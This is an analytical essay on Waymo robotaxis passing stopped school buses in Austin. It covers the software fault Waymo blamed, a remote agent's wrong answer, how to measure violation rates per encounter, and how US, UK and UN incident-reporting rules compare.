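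Austin's cameras kept recording violations. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 since the start of the school year. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some cars may not have received the updates until 17 November, which weakens the five violations as evidence that the updates didn't work.

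The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but it then recorded two or three more violations, and by mid-January the total was 24. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and NHTSA official Topka (2025) had asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company would do so, but Waymo declined. Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

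On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin's figures, however, 19 of the 24 violations date from 20 November or earlier, so NHTSA must have counted incidents from other sources or later months. The number of these additional incidents is unknown because NHTSA treats its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA had not announced a result by early December.

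Waymo said in December 2025 that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). In the recall filing, it stressed that no collision had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. After NHTSA opened the recall query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

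The absence of collisions is weak evidence that illegal passes are safe. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, 24 passes would still produce no collision about 98 per cent of the time.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between stopping for school buses and software features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features had caused no trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

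A car with this fault could detect the bus and begin to yield correctly, so a count of missed detections would have looked normal. Because the fault arose when a change to one part of the software disrupted a feature in another, the millions of miles driven before that change could not have revealed it.

This explanation probably doesn't cover every violation. Austin's head of school transport said that some cars did not stop at all, and FOX 7 Austin describes recordings of cars that kept accelerating past the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. Education Week also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

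On a bus camera, all these failures look much the same. Inside the driving system, they would show up at different observability points.

| Observability point | What engineers could read there | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Bus detected | A school bus on the object list | Cars with the recalled fault slowed or stopped, so they had probably detected the bus |
| Lights and stop arm read | The estimated state of each, with a confidence | Waymo says the Atlanta car could not see them |
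| Bus's intention predicted | The predicted path of the bus | The August release changed this step |
| Rule applied | The reason for moving off | Clearing the way took priority over staying stopped |
| Human answer given | The question, the answer and the response time | A remote worker gave a wrong answer on 12 January 2026 |

NHTSA asked for most of these readings in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it wanted video synchronised with the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and its speed and acceleration. If these did not explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced the decision. The agency also requested all video of remote assistance.

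### The wrong answer from Michigan

Waymo's cars can request help from a person when the software is uncertain. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how this went wrong on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached an Austin school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

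The fix for the August fault could have been working correctly that morning. The car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent the agent the right question. The agent answered incorrectly, and the NTSB has not yet explained why.

Remote assistance is therefore a component with an error rate of its own, and engineers can measure it like any other. Let q be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car asks for help, e the share of those requests to which the agent wrongly answers that it may go, and c the share of wrong answers that the car rejects. Remote assistance then causes violations at a rate per encounter of

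r = q · e · (1 − c)

Suppose the car asks an agent in 5 per cent of encounters, agents wrongly clear it to go in 1 per cent of those cases, and the car always follows the answer. That produces one violation in 2,000 encounters, or one a week for a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* inquiry, that the cars' software can reject suggestions from remote agents. But when the software has requested help to determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the similar example of a traffic light whose colour the car can't determine, and considers it unreasonable to expect the car to catch the agent's mistake. Waymo could require answers from two agents before a car passes anything that might be a school bus,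 but both may well make the same mistake if they see the same unclear image.

Koopman also lists, as conditions for safe remote assistance, that the car must detect when it needs help and that the agent must understand the scene and have the time and authority to resolve it. A developer could check the car's detection by counting the violations in which it never requested help, and the agents' understanding by comparing a sample of their answers with later video.

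Outsiders have almost none of these figures. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo did report an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Neither a slow connection nor an agent without an American driving licence seems likely to have contributed to the Austin incident, though Markey's office raises both possibilities, because the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan.

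Agents take longer to respond when many cars send requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent agents requests to confirm that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo told California's regulator that requests rose far above the usual volume from about 5 p.m. and that response times lengthened. Engineers need to record the slowest responses as well as the average, because the average alone would not show such a surge.

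### Testing whether a fix worked

The simplest measure of a fix is the number of violations v divided by the number of encounters with a stopped bus n:

r = v / n

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. Waymo has said publicly that its fleet encounters thousands a week.

Without n, the count of violations mostly follows the size of the fleet. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in a filing with NHTSA the following spring and 4,488 in November 2026. If each car met as many buses as before and behaved no better, the growth from 3,067 to 4,488 would raise violations by almost half. One of the November recalls concerned a similar fault, in which cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

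The figures below are invented to show how far the count and the rate can diverge.

| Period | Encounters | Violations | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the fix | 20,000 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Eight weeks after, with a larger fleet | 40,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Eight weeks of school holidays | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The violation rate halved after the fix, which the counts alone do not show, but the drop could be due to chance. If the fix had no effect, each of the 24 violations had a two-in-three chance of falling in the second period, and 12 or fewer would do so about 7 per cent of the time. The clean record in the holidays is very weak evidence of improvement, because at the old rate there would be no violations in 500 encounters about 74 per cent of the time.

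Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holiday, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. The statement is still informative about Austin, where every bus had a camera. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025, which would amount to about 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. If the cameras kept working and Waymo's cars met as many buses as before, the cars' behaviour had improved. The statement is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, since the cars may have kept passing buses for several months after the November fix and stopped after a later one.

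To show with 95 per cent confidence that its violation rate is below one in 10,000 encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 2,000 encounters a week, this takes 15 school weeks. By comparison, demonstrating a low rate of fatal collisions takes hundreds of millions of miles.

The count of encounters must not depend on the car's own detector, because a car that fails to recognise a bus will not log an encounter with it. Engineers could instead match the cars' recorded positions with the times and places at which buses extended their stop arms. They could then calculate separate rates for each software version and direction of approach, and for encounters with and without remote assistance. Each rate could serve as an SPI if it had a threshold.

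How Waymo compares with human drivers also depends on the denominator. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* counts violations per vehicle. Just over 100 Waymo cars in Austin had committed 25 violations, or about one for every four cars, compared with one for every 263 other vehicles. Waymo's rate per vehicle was therefore about 65 times higher, but a robotaxi drives much farther in a day than a private car.

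A rough calculation per mile gives a smaller gap. If the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin average 12,000 miles a year, the roughly 7,000 illegal passes that the district now records each year come to one every 3.6 million miles. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025, with one violation about every 450,000 miles, or about eight times the overall rate. Koopman's own calculation, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, gives perhaps ten times. Both comparisons are crude. Including the many vehicles that never go near the district's buses makes human drivers look better, while including Waymo's mileage from the months before the school year began makes Waymo look better.

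Neither figure is a rate per encounter, which Waymo would need to support its claim that it outperforms human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the human rate may be high on some streets. Koopman also notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo, in one statement, claimed only to have invested in exceeding human performance around school buses, not to have achieved it.

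### What the law makes visible

On the day the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed a mandatory crash report five days later. According to Education Week, the company said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, considerably faster than its car did. NHTSA could start investigating immediately because Waymo was legally required to report the crash. Waymo did not have to report the first school bus incident, which NHTSA learned about from the media.

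In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. They have five days to report the more serious ones, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital or the car hits a pedestrian, and they report lesser ones monthly. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the incident need not be reported. NHTSA can still demand data about such an incident, as it did from Waymo, but it has to learn of the incident first.

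The government loosened the order in 2025, mainly for driver assistance systems. School Bus Fleet reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as an efficiency measure that would make American companies more competitive, while safety advocates argued that it reduced accountability.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Regulators can penalise the responsible company even if nobody was hurt. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year, and it creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. TRL has designed a UK monitoring scheme that favours leading indicators, but the scheme still awaits the Act's full implementation, which the government plans for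 the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. It requires a recorder that logs the time of events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. A similar recorder in a robotaxi would have shown only that the system was on before, during and after the vehicle passed the stopped school bus.

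A broader draft UN regulation for automated driving adds in-service monitoring, which would require manufacturers to track safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities that approve their vehicles. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect about six months after formal notification, so this one would not bind manufacturers before 2027 even if adopted on schedule. The United States doesn't apply UN regulations of this type, so it would not cover Waymo's American cars.

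| Rule | Events | Data | Who sees them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US standing order | Crashes | Written report on each crash | NHTSA, and the public with redactions | In use |
| UK Act and TRL's scheme | Traffic infractions and other safety incidents as well as crashes | Information that companies must share, and leading indicators | Government and inspectors, with a public annual report | Act passed, full implementation planned for 2027 |
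| UN Regulation 157 | Switching on and off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | Time-stamped log in the car | Investigators, under national law | In force for lane-keeping systems |
| UN regulation for automated driving | Safety-relevant events in service | Manufacturer's reports and an on-board log | Approval authorities | Not yet in force |

Any rule that relies on the company's own reports can miss violations that the company hasn't noticed, as the Austin case shows. On 12 January, a human told the car that no signals were active. Unless somebody checked the recording later, the company's log would show an ordinary trip past a bus, although the district's camera recorded a violation. In Atlanta, according to Koopman, reports depended on people who happened to catch a robotaxi committing a violation.

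### The case against wider reporting

Companies object first to the cost of reporting. Reporting every braking manoeuvre or narrow gap that meets researchers' proposed near-miss measures would overwhelm a regulator, but reporting only violations and encounters would cost much less. If the fleet had 2,000 bus encounters a week and saved 500 megabytes of video and data for each, it would produce one terabyte a week, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Waymo already searches its logs for poor driving, and in October 2025 its engineers were tracking the rate of school bus violations. The greater expense would be paying people at both the company and the regulator to check the reports.

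Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a competitor could use planned paths and predictions to work out how the software behaves. Waymo's public reply to NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision has answers redacted, as do Tesla's filings. A regulator could keep the detailed recordings confidential and publish only the violations, the encounters and the software version. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage by city, which weakens any objection that encounter counts would reveal how intensively it uses its fleet in each one.

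The hardest problem is that reporting can discourage developers from looking for violations. If regulators penalise every reported violation, the developer that searches its recordings most thoroughly will appear the most dangerous. It may then define violations narrowly, keep less data or leave doubtful cases unexamined. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety-relevant information, but that doesn't cover information a company never recorded. Requiring cars to save specific events, such as every pass within 50 metres of a bus, would give companies less discretion, though it would work only for buses that the car detects.

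Outside records such as bus camera footage help here, and Koopman suggests that school districts consider installing cameras before robotaxis arrive. But Austin's supplier, BusPatrol, charges the district nothing up front and recovers its costs from fines, so it has little financial incentive to count cars that stop. A district that wants to know whether a fix worked would have to ask BusPatrol to count those cars as well as the violations.
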